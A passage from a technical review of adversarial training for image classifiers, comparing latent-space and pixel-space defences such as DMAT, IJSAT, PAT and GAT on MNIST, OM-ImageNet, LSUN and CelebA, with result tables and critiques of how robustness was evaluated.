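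They also argue that robustness on generated pairs is enough to rule out adversarial examples near real images. This doesn't follow if the classifier receives the attacked image rather than the generated image nearest to it, because the triangle inequality limits distances between images, not differences between the classifier's outputs. In the linear example from the previous section, the classifier with weights (1, 0, 10) withstands the latent attack but not the pixel attack. The method therefore still needs pixel attacks in training.

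### The training loop on MNIST

Jalal and colleagues started with a classifier that they had trained on pixel attacks for 200 epochs (passes over the training data), with an L2 radius of 1.5 and 40 attack steps. The generator was a small VAE. They then repeated this loop about ten times:

1. Search for 50 pairs of codes whose images are close but get different outputs.
2. Take a single gradient step that makes the outputs on each pair more alike, with the loss multiplied by 0.01.
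3. Train on pixel attacks for five epochs.

The latent attack accounts for very little of this training. Its ten rounds use about 500 pairs and ten updates, while the fifty epochs of pixel training use about 2.75 million attacked images. The method therefore needs much less compute than DMAT, which runs a latent search on every batch.

Jalal and colleagues report that using the latent attack too often, and so training on too many generated pairs, may make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts and guess at random on real digits. They tried gaps of three, five and eight epochs between latent batches, and five worked best.

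The results on the MNIST test set, in percent, were:

| Attack (L2) | Pixel training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| Radius 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87 | 91.82 | 96.25 |
| Radius 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |
| Radius 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90 | 68.86 | 95.16 |

(The text of the paper gives gains of 8% over the starting classifier and at least 5% over the previous best. At radius 1.5, the table shows 6.3 and 4.4 points.)

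Jalal and colleagues observed that with pixel training, the classifier eventually reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stays at about 90% on the test images. They hypothesize that the ten small updates have such an effect because the generated pairs, which don't come from training images, push the classifier out of this state, and further pixel training then leads it to a better solution. Replacing the latent update with a random change of the same size would show whether the pairs themselves matter, but they don't report this control.

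### Could gradient masking explain the MNIST result?

The Robust Manifold Defense's accuracy at radius 2.5 is surprisingly high. When the radius increases from 1.5 to 2.5, accuracy falls by 14 points for the pixel-trained classifier and 22 for TRADES, but by only one for the Robust Manifold Defense, although it never trained at the larger radius. One possible explanation is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead an attack to them. The table can't rule this out because it includes only PGD, which depends on the gradient.

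This kind of masking does occur on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested an L∞-trained classifier with L2 attacks of radius 2. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the classifier's answers but not its gradients. They traced the gap to the first layer, whose learned filters ignore any pixel value below 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black (0), so a small change to them has almost no effect on the output and their gradient is close to zero. An L2 attack of radius 2 could raise about 40 of them past the threshold, but an attacker can't tell from the gradient which ones to choose.

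Running PGD for longer doesn't reveal gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh's PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 40 starting points and still missed most of the adversarial examples. So the close agreement between the results for 40 and 100 steps in Jalal and colleagues' table isn't evidence against masking.

Training on several attacks together can cause masking even when training on one of them alone does not. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on L2 attacks, the type Jalal and colleagues used in training, and it showed no masking. It scored 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. But masking appeared when Tramèr and Boneh trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. One such classifier scored 75.7% under L2 PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

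Their L2-trained classifier, which used the same network design and was trained at radius 2, kept 71.8% accuracy at that radius against all their L2 attacks combined. An accuracy of 95% at radius 2.5 would be a very large improvement on that from ten small updates.

A few standard checks would settle the question. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends adding gradient-free attacks, testing with attacks other than the one used in training, and increasing the radius until accuracy falls to zero. For MNIST, it notes that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9. That doesn't rule out high accuracy at 2.5, but if accuracy under PGD were still high at 9, the attack would be failing. Jalal and colleagues released their trained classifier, so other researchers can run these checks. Until someone does, it is best to treat 96.26%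 and 95.21% as upper limits on its robustness.

### Latent robustness on faces, and Defense-GAN

The MNIST table covers only pixel attacks, so it doesn't show whether alternation protects against latent ones. Jalal and colleagues measured protection against latent attacks on CelebA, with a classifier that distinguishes male from female faces. They trained it without pixel attacks, and every update combined the ordinary loss with the latent term, using pairs from a 500-step search.

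Before this training, 93% of the pairs found by a 10,000-step search were within the distance limit, and 57% of those received different labels. Afterwards, all the pairs were within the limit and 22% received different labels. The latent term therefore reduced the classifier's sensitivity along the manifold, while clean accuracy stayed at 97%.

Adding invert-and-classify at test time lowered the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy from 97% to 84%, while the latent-trained classifier reached 90% with it. Under a PGD attack of size 0.05, the ordinary classifier scored 70% and the latent-trained classifier 84%, both with invert-and-classify. These results are weak evidence of pixel robustness because the replacement step blocks the gradients that PGD needs.

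Jalal and colleagues also searched the latent space for images within the pixel limit that fool Defense-GAN. This attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack by Athalye and colleagues. The search averaged the loss over small random changes to each generated image, because Defense-GAN's inversion may return a slightly different image.

### Adding the two losses

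DMAT gives both attacks equal weight on every batch:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i)+d),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i+v)),\,y_i\big) \Big\}$$

For each training image $i$, with stored StyleGAN code $w_i$, the program runs a five-step pixel attack and a separate five-step latent attack, both starting from the reconstruction $G(w_i)$. It then updates the classifier once, on the sum of the two losses. Lin and colleagues used the same radii as for AT and OM-AT, so the three methods are directly comparable.

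The loss is also easy to change. Lin and colleagues combined DMAT with TRADES:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \beta\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i+d)\big) + \beta\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(G(w_i+v))\big)$$

with $x_i = G(w_i)$. Only the first term uses the correct label. This doesn't solve the problem of shifts that change the true label, because the other two terms still train the classifier to give the original and the changed image the same answer.

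The table gives accuracies in percent on OM-ImageNet. The "worst case" column counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all three of Lin and colleagues' pixel attacks: the fast single-step method, PGD-50, and PGD with momentum.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 (pixel) | Worst case (pixel) | OM-PGD-50 (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| AT | 73.31 | 38.88 | 38.80 | 7.23 |
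| OM-AT, five latent steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 27.53 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 36.66 | 20.53 |
| TRADES | 69.88 | 46.06 | – | 8.92 |
| DMAT with TRADES | 73.17 | 42.57 | – | 26.82 |

Compared with AT, DMAT gains 4.7 points of clean accuracy and 13.3 points under the latent attack, but loses 1.0 point under PGD-50. The loss grows to 2.1 points in the worst-case column because the other two attacks cause almost no errors in AT beyond those from PGD-50, but cause more in DMAT. All three attacks use gradients, so a stricter test such as AutoAttack might widen the gap.

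Almost all of DMAT's pixel robustness is a gain over OM-AT, but DMAT is 7.0 points less accurate under the latent attack. The two have nearly the same clean accuracy, so on this dataset, pixel training doesn't cause its usual drop in clean accuracy when the classifier also trains on latent perturbations. However, single-step OM-AT reached 80.77% on clean images, 2.8 points higher than DMAT.

Adding the latent term to TRADES has a similar effect. It raises clean accuracy by 3.3 points and latent robustness by 17.9, and lowers pixel robustness by 3.5. Clean accuracy rises even though the extra term reduces the relative weight of the only term that uses the labels. This version nearly matches OM-AT under the latent attack and is 4.7 points better than plain DMAT under the pixel attack, but its clean accuracy is 4.8 points lower.

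Differences of a few points may not be reliable, because each figure appears to come from one training run. Lau and colleagues later reported different results for TRADES on the same dataset, with 72.34% clean accuracy, 47.76% under PGD-50 and 10.04% under OM-PGD-50. Compared with these results, the latent term raises clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and lowers pixel robustness by 5.2, but it still raises latent robustness by 16.8.

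An attacker can also choose the better attack for each image. Accuracy then can't exceed the lower of the two robust accuracies, so it is at most 20.5% for DMAT, 7.2% for AT and 0.1% for OM-AT. DMAT is a clear improvement by this measure, but it still misclassifies at least 79.5% of images under such an attack.

### Does protection against one attack have to cost some of the other?

For some pairs of attacks, a trade-off in robustness is unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this using a version of the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues described earlier. It has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with the label. A small L∞ attack can reverse the correlation of all the weak features at once, and an L1 attack can flip the strong feature.

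If the L∞ attack reverses the weak features of a class 1 example, its strong feature still points to class 1 but its weak features point to class −1. If the L1 attack flips the strong feature of a class −1 example, the result has exactly the same distribution but the opposite correct label. Any answer the classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

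This argument applies to pixel and latent attacks only if the two can make images of different classes look alike. In the three-pixel example they can't, because the classifier with weights (1, 0, 0) withstands both. Where DMAT does worse than AT or OM-AT on OM-ImageNet, the cause could be such a conflict, but it could also be the limits of a 20-epoch training run or of the network.

Tramèr and Boneh also compared two ways of training on several attacks. One averages the losses, which is what DMAT does apart from a constant factor. The other trains on whichever attack gives the higher loss for each image. On CIFAR-10 with L∞ and L1 attacks, averaging gave 59.4% accuracy against an attacker who picks the better attack, and training on the higher-loss attack gave 61.1%. The best possible accuracy without a trade-off between the attacks would have been 66.2%, so the choice of method made less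 difference than the accuracy lost by covering both attacks.

### Both perturbations in one image

DMAT trains its classifier on images with a latent shift and on images with pixel noise, but never on an image with both, and an attacker can combine them. In the three-pixel example, a classifier with weights (1, 0, 5) withstands each attack alone, with a worst score of 0.4 under the pixel attack and 0.2 under the latent attack. If the attacker shifts the code and then adds pixel noise, both at full strength, the score drops to 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4.

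Combining two attacks can be more effective than using either alone, even when the attacker has to split a fixed budget between them. Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, allowing a fraction β of one attack's limit and 1 − β of the other's. On MNIST, the accuracy of a classifier trained on both attacks fell from 83.8% against the better single attack to 62.6% against the mixture. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing two kinds of Lp noise hardly helped the attacker. A latent shift through a deep generator probably resembles a rotation more than added noise, so DMAT may well be vulnerable to mixed attacks, but Lin and colleagues tested each attack only separately.

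Lau and colleagues train on the combination directly. Their attack solves

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\|v\|_\infty\le\eta} L\Big(f\big(G(G^{-1}(x)+v)+d\big),\,y\Big)$$

where $G$ is a flow, so that $G^{-1}(x)$ is the exact code of the image. Setting $v=0$ gives the ordinary pixel attack and setting $d=0$ gives the ordinary latent attack. The maximum is therefore at least as high as either of DMAT's two losses, and training that lowers it also limits both of them. With a GAN, this would hold only for images that the generator can reproduce exactly.

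The attack updates both perturbations at every step:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha_v\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_v L), \qquad\quad d \leftarrow d + \alpha_d\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_d L)$$

The printed formulas leave out the previous values of $v$ and $d$, but the paper describes the procedure as similar to PGD. On OM-ImageNet, Lau and colleagues used the same radii as Lin and colleagues. They took five steps, with step sizes of 0.005 for the code and 1/255 for the pixels.

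One backward pass gives both gradients. The gradient for $d$ is the ordinary pixel gradient, and backpropagating it through the generator gives the gradient for $v$. A joint attack therefore takes no more computation than a latent attack alone, and less than DMAT's two separate searches.

A flow's latent shift is less restricted than a GAN's. The Glow model that Lau and colleagues used divides its code into four levels. When they shifted only the first level, the change to the image resembled pixel noise, while shifting higher levels produced changes that followed the subject's shape more closely. Yet they found that flow perturbations alone don't protect against pixel attacks, so they keep the separate term $d$.

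### Mixing images before the attack

The complete method, Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training (IJSAT), adds mixup to the joint attack. An earlier method, interpolated adversarial training (IAT), attacks two images separately and blends the results. The blended perturbation is usually not the worst one for the blended image. For example, if the two perturbations change a pixel in opposite directions, they partly cancel out.

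IJSAT reverses the order. For each pair of images it

1. draws a mixing weight $\alpha$ and blends the images into $\alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j$,
2. computes the code of the blend with the flow,
3. runs the joint attack on the blend, raising $\alpha L(\cdot,y_i) + (1-\alpha)L(\cdot,y_j)$, and
4. updates the classifier to lower this same loss.

Most of the blends are mild. Lau and colleagues draw the weight from a beta distribution, presumably with both parameters equal to 0.1 (they print one as −0.1, which isn't possible). In about four out of five draws, one of the images contributes more than 90% of the blend.

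The table gives the results on OM-ImageNet in percent. MART is a variant of pixel training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The TRADES figures come from Lau and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 (pixel) | OM-PGD-50 (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | 76.75 | 37.58 | 9.41 |
| MART | 72.86 | 45.43 | 8.61 |
| TRADES | 72.34 | 47.76 | 10.04 |
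| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |
| IJSAT | 73.72 | 50.85 | 23.92 |

IJSAT is 13 points better than DMAT under the pixel attack and 3.4 points better under the latent one. Its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower than DMAT's and one point below normal training, so it loses DMAT's improvement on clean images. It is the only combined method with higher pixel robustness than pixel training alone, by 12 points over AT but only 3 over TRADES.

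DMAT with TRADES is still more accurate than IJSAT under the latent attack (26.82% versus 23.92%), with nearly the same clean accuracy. It would therefore be the better choice against an attacker who always uses the latent attack, but IJSAT is 8 points better under pixel attacks.

The joint perturbation seems to produce most of IJSAT's gain. When Lau and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, it accounted for nearly all the extra pixel robustness, and IAT's low score also suggests that mixup isn't enough. A larger attack budget doesn't fully explain the gain, because doubling AT's pixel radius on CIFAR-10 gave similar pixel robustness but 14 points less clean accuracy. However, a TRADES classifier that had never trained on latent shifts withstood the joint attack on CIFAR-10 slightly better than IJSAT did. With a flow and a radius of 0.02, the latent perturbation may add little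 to a strong pixel attack.

It is also unclear which generator produced the OM-ImageNet result. Lau and colleagues say they used Glow for all their own models, and they describe training a Glow model on this dataset. But they also say they didn't need a flow model like Glow for this dataset, because every image already has a stored StyleGAN code. If they trained with Glow and tested with StyleGAN, the 23.92% would show that latent robustness can carry over from one generator to another. If they used the stored codes for both, it would show only robustness to the generator used in training. Mixing would also work differently with the stored codes, because averaging two StyleGAN codes produces a new picture rather than a blend of the two originals.

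### Using a diffusion model as the generator

Recent latent searches often use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes the standard procedure for attacking image classifiers. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy code for a photograph, then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the denoising steps to update this code. Extra loss terms preserve the picture's layout. Later versions run PGD on the codes of Stable Diffusion or apply the same idea to face recognition.

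The computation this search requires is a problem for adversarial training, which has to repeat the search for every batch. If producing an image takes 50 denoising steps, a five-step attack requires 250 forward and backward passes through the model. DMAT would need these passes in addition to its pixel attack.

*Latent Transfer Attack* avoids most of this computation because it changes only the code of the diffusion model's VAE. It doesn't require training a new generator, and each attack step takes one pass through the decoder, with no denoising. Because the VAE has an encoder, a version of DMAT built on that VAE also wouldn't need the slow inversion that Lin and colleagues ran for every image. The decoder doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly, though, so a joint attack with $v=0$ would start from a slightly different image than the pixel attack.

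## Does the protection extend to attacks not used in training?

The protection partly extends to attacks not used in training. On OM-ImageNet, DMAT was more accurate than L∞ adversarial training under all seven attacks not used to train either model, by 6.5 points on average. Latent training alone protected mainly against fog, snow and warping, and hardly at all against fine noise. However, these tests didn't include L2 adversarial training, which protects against unfamiliar attacks much better than L∞ training does. There is very little evidence on whether training with one generator protects against latent attacks made with another.

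### The suite of unforeseen attacks

The seven attacks come from the 2019 benchmark by Kang and colleagues, whose results for L∞ training appeared in the introduction. Each attack starts from an ordinary image and searches over a different kind of change:

| Attack | What the attacker optimises |
|---|---|
| Fog | The settings of an algorithm that normally draws random fog |
| Snow | The intensity and direction of snowflakes at random positions |
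| Elastic | A smooth field of small shifts that warps the image |
| Gabor | The orientation and width of striped noise patterns |
| JPEG | The frequency values that JPEG compression stores for each small block |
| L2 and L1 | Pixel values, within an L2 or L1 limit |

Random fog or snow barely affects a classifier, but these attacks do far more harm because they are optimised. Optimised snowflakes cause confident errors even though they are fainter than random ones.

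Kang and colleagues tested each attack at several strengths. The weakest lowers the accuracy of a classifier trained on that attack by no more than about three percentage points. The strongest either lowers that classifier's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. They found that the choice of strength can change the conclusion. One L2-trained classifier seemed to withstand elastic warping at small strengths but failed at large ones.

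### Results on OM-ImageNet

Lin and colleagues ran the suite on the classifiers from their cross-test. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Attack | Normal | AT | OM-AT, one step | OM-AT, five steps | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.03 | 19.76 | 11.12 | 22.39 | 31.78 |
| Snow | 0.06 | 46.39 | 13.82 | 28.38 | 51.19 |
| Elastic | 1.20 | 50.32 | 34.07 | 48.74 | 56.09 |
| Gabor | 0.03 | 50.43 | 1.50 | 5.19 | 51.61 |
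| JPEG | 0.00 | 10.23 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 14.31 |
| L2 | 1.70 | 41.98 | 2.27 | 5.92 | 51.36 |
| L1 | 0.00 | 21.21 | 8.59 | 14.67 | 29.68 |

Five-step OM-AT beat pixel training against fog and came within two points of it against elastic warping, although it was trained on no pixel attacks. Its accuracy stayed below 6% under the Gabor, JPEG and L2 attacks. Latent training may protect against changes that resemble the generator's own, which would explain this pattern. Fog and warping alter an image smoothly over large areas, as many latent perturbations do, while a generator rarely produces fine stripes or noise.

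DMAT did better on every attack than AT or OM-AT, the two methods it combines. Under the L2 attack, its accuracy was 51.36%, compared with 41.98% for AT and 5.92% for OM-AT, so adding the latent loss to AT improves protection even though the latent loss provides little by itself.

Some of DMAT's advantage over AT comes from its higher clean accuracy (77.96% against 73.31%). We can remove this effect by dividing each accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. From AT to DMAT, this share rises from 27% to 41% for fog and from 57% to 66% for L2. It falls from 69% to 66% for Gabor noise, so DMAT's small lead there is due to clean accuracy alone.

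The gains are also less consistent when TRADES replaces ordinary adversarial training:

| Attack | TRADES | DMAT with TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 18.14 | 30.64 | +12.50 |
| Snow | 47.63 | 46.62 | −1.01 |
| Elastic | 53.32 | 56.38 | +3.06 |
| Gabor | 54.33 | 53.43 | −0.90 |
| JPEG | 14.06 | 23.62 | +9.56 |
| L2 | 46.36 | 55.09 | +8.73 |

The gains against fog and L2 are about the same size as before, and the gain against JPEG more than doubles, but the advantage on snow and Gabor noise disappears.

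Lin and colleagues left out the suite's highest strengths because they used untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, while Kang and colleagues' attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer. This is reasonable, since an untargeted attack does more damage at the same strength. But they report only one accuracy per attack and don't state the attack's strength, so we can't tell whether DMAT's advantage would last as the attacks get stronger.

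Another reason to doubt the L1 results is that the paper lists the same four L1 accuracies, to two decimals, for the adversarially trained classifiers on natural photographs, although all the other columns differ. One of the two L1 columns was probably copied by mistake. Without L1, DMAT's average advantage over AT is 6.2 points instead of 6.5.

### Would L2 training have done as well?

The pixel-trained classifiers in Lin and colleagues' comparison were all trained on L∞ attacks. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline for their suite, because its best mean score on the six attacks other than L∞ and L2 was 50.7, against 42.3 for L∞ training. The best L2-trained classifier had lower clean accuracy than the best L∞-trained one (76.8% against 83.9%), but another L2-trained classifier with 82.3% clean accuracy still scored 46.8. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice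 the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, found an even larger difference. Their main subject is perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which also aims at attacks the defender hasn't foreseen but needs no generator. The attacker may change the pixels in any way, as long as a neural network's internal description of the image stays nearly the same:

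$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L\big(f(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Here $\phi(x)$ contains the network's activations for the image $x$, scaled so that every layer contributes to the distance, which is a version of LPIPS. The network can be a separate one or the classifier itself. A limit on this distance is harder to enforce than a limit on pixel values, so the training attack adds a penalty that grows once the distance exceeds ε.

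The table shows their results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet for three attacks that none of these classifiers trained on. The spatial attack shifts pixels, much like elastic warping, and the recolouring attack changes colours across the whole image. Figures are accuracies in percent, and the mean covers only these three attacks.

| Training | Clean | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Mean | Strongest perceptual attack |
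|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 36.9 | 0.5 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 2.4 |

Switching from L∞ to L2 attacks in training doubled the mean but lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. DMAT's gain over L∞ training is much smaller, although the datasets and attack strengths differ. L2 training could therefore match or exceed DMAT's results against the L2, L1 and JPEG attacks. DMAT is more likely to outperform L2 training against fog, because fog is the only attack in Kang and colleagues' suite against which L2 training didn't substantially help.

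PAT did better still, mainly because it was more accurate against the spatial attack, but the averages Laidlaw and colleagues report overstate its lead. They tested five attacks, so a classifier trained on one of them faces four unseen attacks, but the reported averages match the sum of four accuracies divided by five. Dividing by four raises the L2-trained classifier's average from 31.5% to 39.2%, compared with 46.4% for PAT. A stricter measure doesn't have this problem, because it counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all five attacks. PAT scored 32.5% on this measure, L2 training 12.3% and L∞ training 0.5%.

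PAT withstood five unfamiliar attacks fairly well, but a stronger version of its own training attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, as the last column of the table shows. Good results on any fixed suite of attacks therefore don't rule out an effective attack outside it.

### Generative adversarial training

Generative adversarial training (GAT), Poursaeed and colleagues' method, is designed to protect against unforeseen attacks by letting the latent search make more kinds of change. The search changes two sets of variables in StyleGAN. The style variables, which the network computes from the intermediate code $w$, control each layer. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the early layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones colours and materials. The noise variables are random single-channel images that StyleGAN adds at each layer to create fine detail.

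The attack starts from a randomly generated image instead of a photograph, so it needs no inversion. It then updates the style variables $s$ and the noise variables $n$:

$$s \leftarrow s-\alpha_s\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_s L\big(f(G(s,n)),\,y_{\text{low}}\big), \qquad n \leftarrow n-\alpha_n\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_n L\big(f(G(s,n)),\,y_{\text{low}}\big)$$

The class $y_{\text{low}}$ has the lowest predicted probability for the original image. The minus signs make the attack lower the loss for this wrong class, which worked better than raising the loss for the original prediction. On LSUN, the step sizes were 0.004 for style and 0.2 for noise.

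GAT limits the number of attack steps rather than setting a radius. It trains only on adversarial images that fool the classifier within ten steps, so no style variable moves by more than 0.04 and no noise variable by more than 2. In a sample of 1,000 images, untargeted attacks on LSUN took an average of 6.8 steps through the style variables and 3.7 through the noise. The number of steps varied widely, so the cap excludes some of the slower attacks, whose images are the most likely to look unnatural. Poursaeed and colleagues attack pairs of neighbouring layers separately to make the examples more varied. Half of the training images are clean.

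They tested GAT on the ten scene classes of LSUN, on male and female faces from CelebA-HQ (30,000 photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels), and on CIFAR-10. The accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | GAT attack, before | GAT attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| CelebA-HQ | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |

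Clean accuracy improved by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, with no measure of variation between runs, but it improved in every comparison. A classifier that distinguishes cars from cats also improved by 0.6 points on ImageNet photographs, although it was trained on LSUN. Segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, improved from 67.9% to 69.1% with a generator that turns a map of labels into a photograph.

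The step cap alone doesn't explain the gains. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on pixel attacks of only two or five steps, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points across LSUN and CelebA-HQ.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Poursaeed and colleagues showed online workers 4,800 attacked LSUN images, half changed through the style variables and half through the noise. Three workers labeled each image, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% of the style images and 99.7% of the noise images. In Song and colleagues' study of their older attack, agreement was only 84% to 91%. Better labels may be one reason GAT raised clean accuracy while training on the older attack lowered it.

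The attacks also did little to reduce the images' realism. Workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images to be real photographs, compared with 74.3% of those altered by noise-based attacks and 70.8% of those altered by style-based ones. The paper doesn't report how often workers recognised real photographs as real, so we don't know how far short of real photographs the unaltered images fell.

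These are the best label checks for any method in this report, but if the workers saw only attacks on the original classifier, the share of wrong labels could be higher later in training. The ten-step cap only limits this risk.

### GAT against perceptual training

Poursaeed and colleagues then compared GAT with other defences on LSUN. One of them, AdvProp, trains on both clean and attacked images, using separate normalisation layers for each to protect clean accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a column for each training method and a row for each test. The last row gives the paper's mean for "unseen" attacks.

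| Test | GAT | PAT | PGD | AdvProp | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.5 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 88.6 |
| GAT attack | 78.4 | 18.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| PGD attack | 39.4 | 40.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Spatial attack | 47.8 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 66.0 | 0.4 |
| Recolouring attack | 52.3 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| Perceptual attack | 28.9 | 30.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
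| Reported mean | 42.1 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 22.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The reported means can't be compared directly because each averages a different set of attacks. GAT's mean includes the perceptual attack, while PAT's includes the GAT attack, on which PAT scored only 18.3%. AdvProp's mean includes PGD, the attack it trained on, and drops to about 14% without it. PAT's four figures average 36.8%, not the reported 36.5%.

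A fairer comparison uses the three attacks that neither GAT nor PAT trained on: PGD, spatial and recolouring. GAT averages 46.5% on these and PAT 43.0%. Nearly all the difference comes from recolouring, where GAT leads by 9.8 points. It leads by 1.5 points on the spatial attack and trails by 0.7 on PGD.

GAT's larger advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 17 points higher than PAT's. If we again divide by clean accuracy, about 59% of the images that PAT classifies correctly are still classified correctly under an average attack, compared with 52% for GAT. GAT's higher clean accuracy would still make it the better choice where most images aren't attacked.

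GAT's 39.4% under PGD is the most surprising figure, because its training included no pixel attacks and OM-AT failed almost completely against PGD on OM-ImageNet. The noise variables could explain some of the difference, because in the last layers they have the same resolution as the image, so shifting them is closer to adding pixel noise than shifting a StyleGAN code is. The test attack may also have been weak. The paper doesn't give its radius or number of steps, and a single-step attack greatly overstated OM-AT's robustness. Testing GAT with AutoAttack would help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the 39.4% is weak evidence that latent training protects against pixel noise.

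The perceptual row has a similar gap, because Poursaeed and colleagues don't say which perceptual attack they used. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two, and on their ImageNet subset PAT scored 29.2% against one and 2.4% against the other. GAT scored 28.9%, nearly matching PAT against the attack that was used, but a stronger one might leave both close to zero.

### Attacks made with another generator

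Latent training could fail to carry over to another generator for the same reason that it fails against pixel noise. In the three-pixel example, the generator never changes the third pixel, so a classifier with weights (1, 0, 10) withstands the latent attack. Now suppose that an attacker uses a different generator, which leaves the second pixel at 0 and changes the third instead:

$$G'(z_1,z_2)=(2z_1,\;0,\;0.2z_2)$$

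With the same latent radius of 0.4, the worst score is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier fails. Training protected it against changes to the first pixel, which both generators make, but not against changes that only the new one makes. For real images, the protection depends on how much the changes made by two good generators overlap, which we can only find out by experiment.

Few experiments test this. OM-AT, DMAT and GAT all achieved their high accuracies under latent attacks in tests with the generator used in training. The closest to a direct test is in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, described earlier, where training on images from a fixed generator failed against a generator that kept learning from the classifier. Xiao and colleagues approximate the manifold in two ways, with a neural generator and with the directions in which the data varies most. Training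 on attacks from one and testing on attacks from the other would be an easy first experiment.

Attackers now have many more generators to choose from. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) lists several attacks built on diffusion models, including DiffAttack, which changes the model's latent code instead of the pixels. Some newer attacks change the generator itself. *TRAIL* (2025) adjusts the diffusion model's weights during the attack, because a model that strictly reproduces natural images restricts the attacker too much. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains a latent diffusion model to produce adversarial images. A defender can't prepare for these attacks by sampling one generator's learned manifold, since the attacker changes which images the generator can produce.

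Two attacks from 2026 would make good current tests. *Latent Transfer Attack*, which optimises the code of Stable Diffusion's VAE, would suit a classifier trained with StyleGAN because the two generators differ in structure and training data. It also gets past defences that try to clean the image first. With ResNet-50 as the stand-in classifier, it succeeded on 63.9% of images after a diffusion model had tried to remove the perturbation, compared with 35.5% for the best competing attack.

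The test would also need to measure reconstruction error separately, because in this study encoding and decoding the images without an attack produced an average success rate of 10.2%. The attack is fairly visible, as eight participants judged only 19% of the attacked images to be unmodified, against 91.5% of the clean ones. They didn't label the contents, so the study doesn't show how often the attacked images kept their true class.

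Visibility could also provide the common scale that latent radii lack. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They then set different attacks to strengths that people noticed about equally often. Doing this for a StyleGAN attack and a Stable Diffusion attack would let researchers compare a classifier's accuracy under each.

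*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) searches a generator's latent space without using the classifier's gradients, so gradient masking can't mislead the search. It fits a statistical model that predicts how close each latent code comes to producing a chosen wrong answer, and a second model that corrects the first one's errors. To map many different failures instead of just one, it sends some new queries to the predicted edge of the region that fools the classifier and others to the region's interior.

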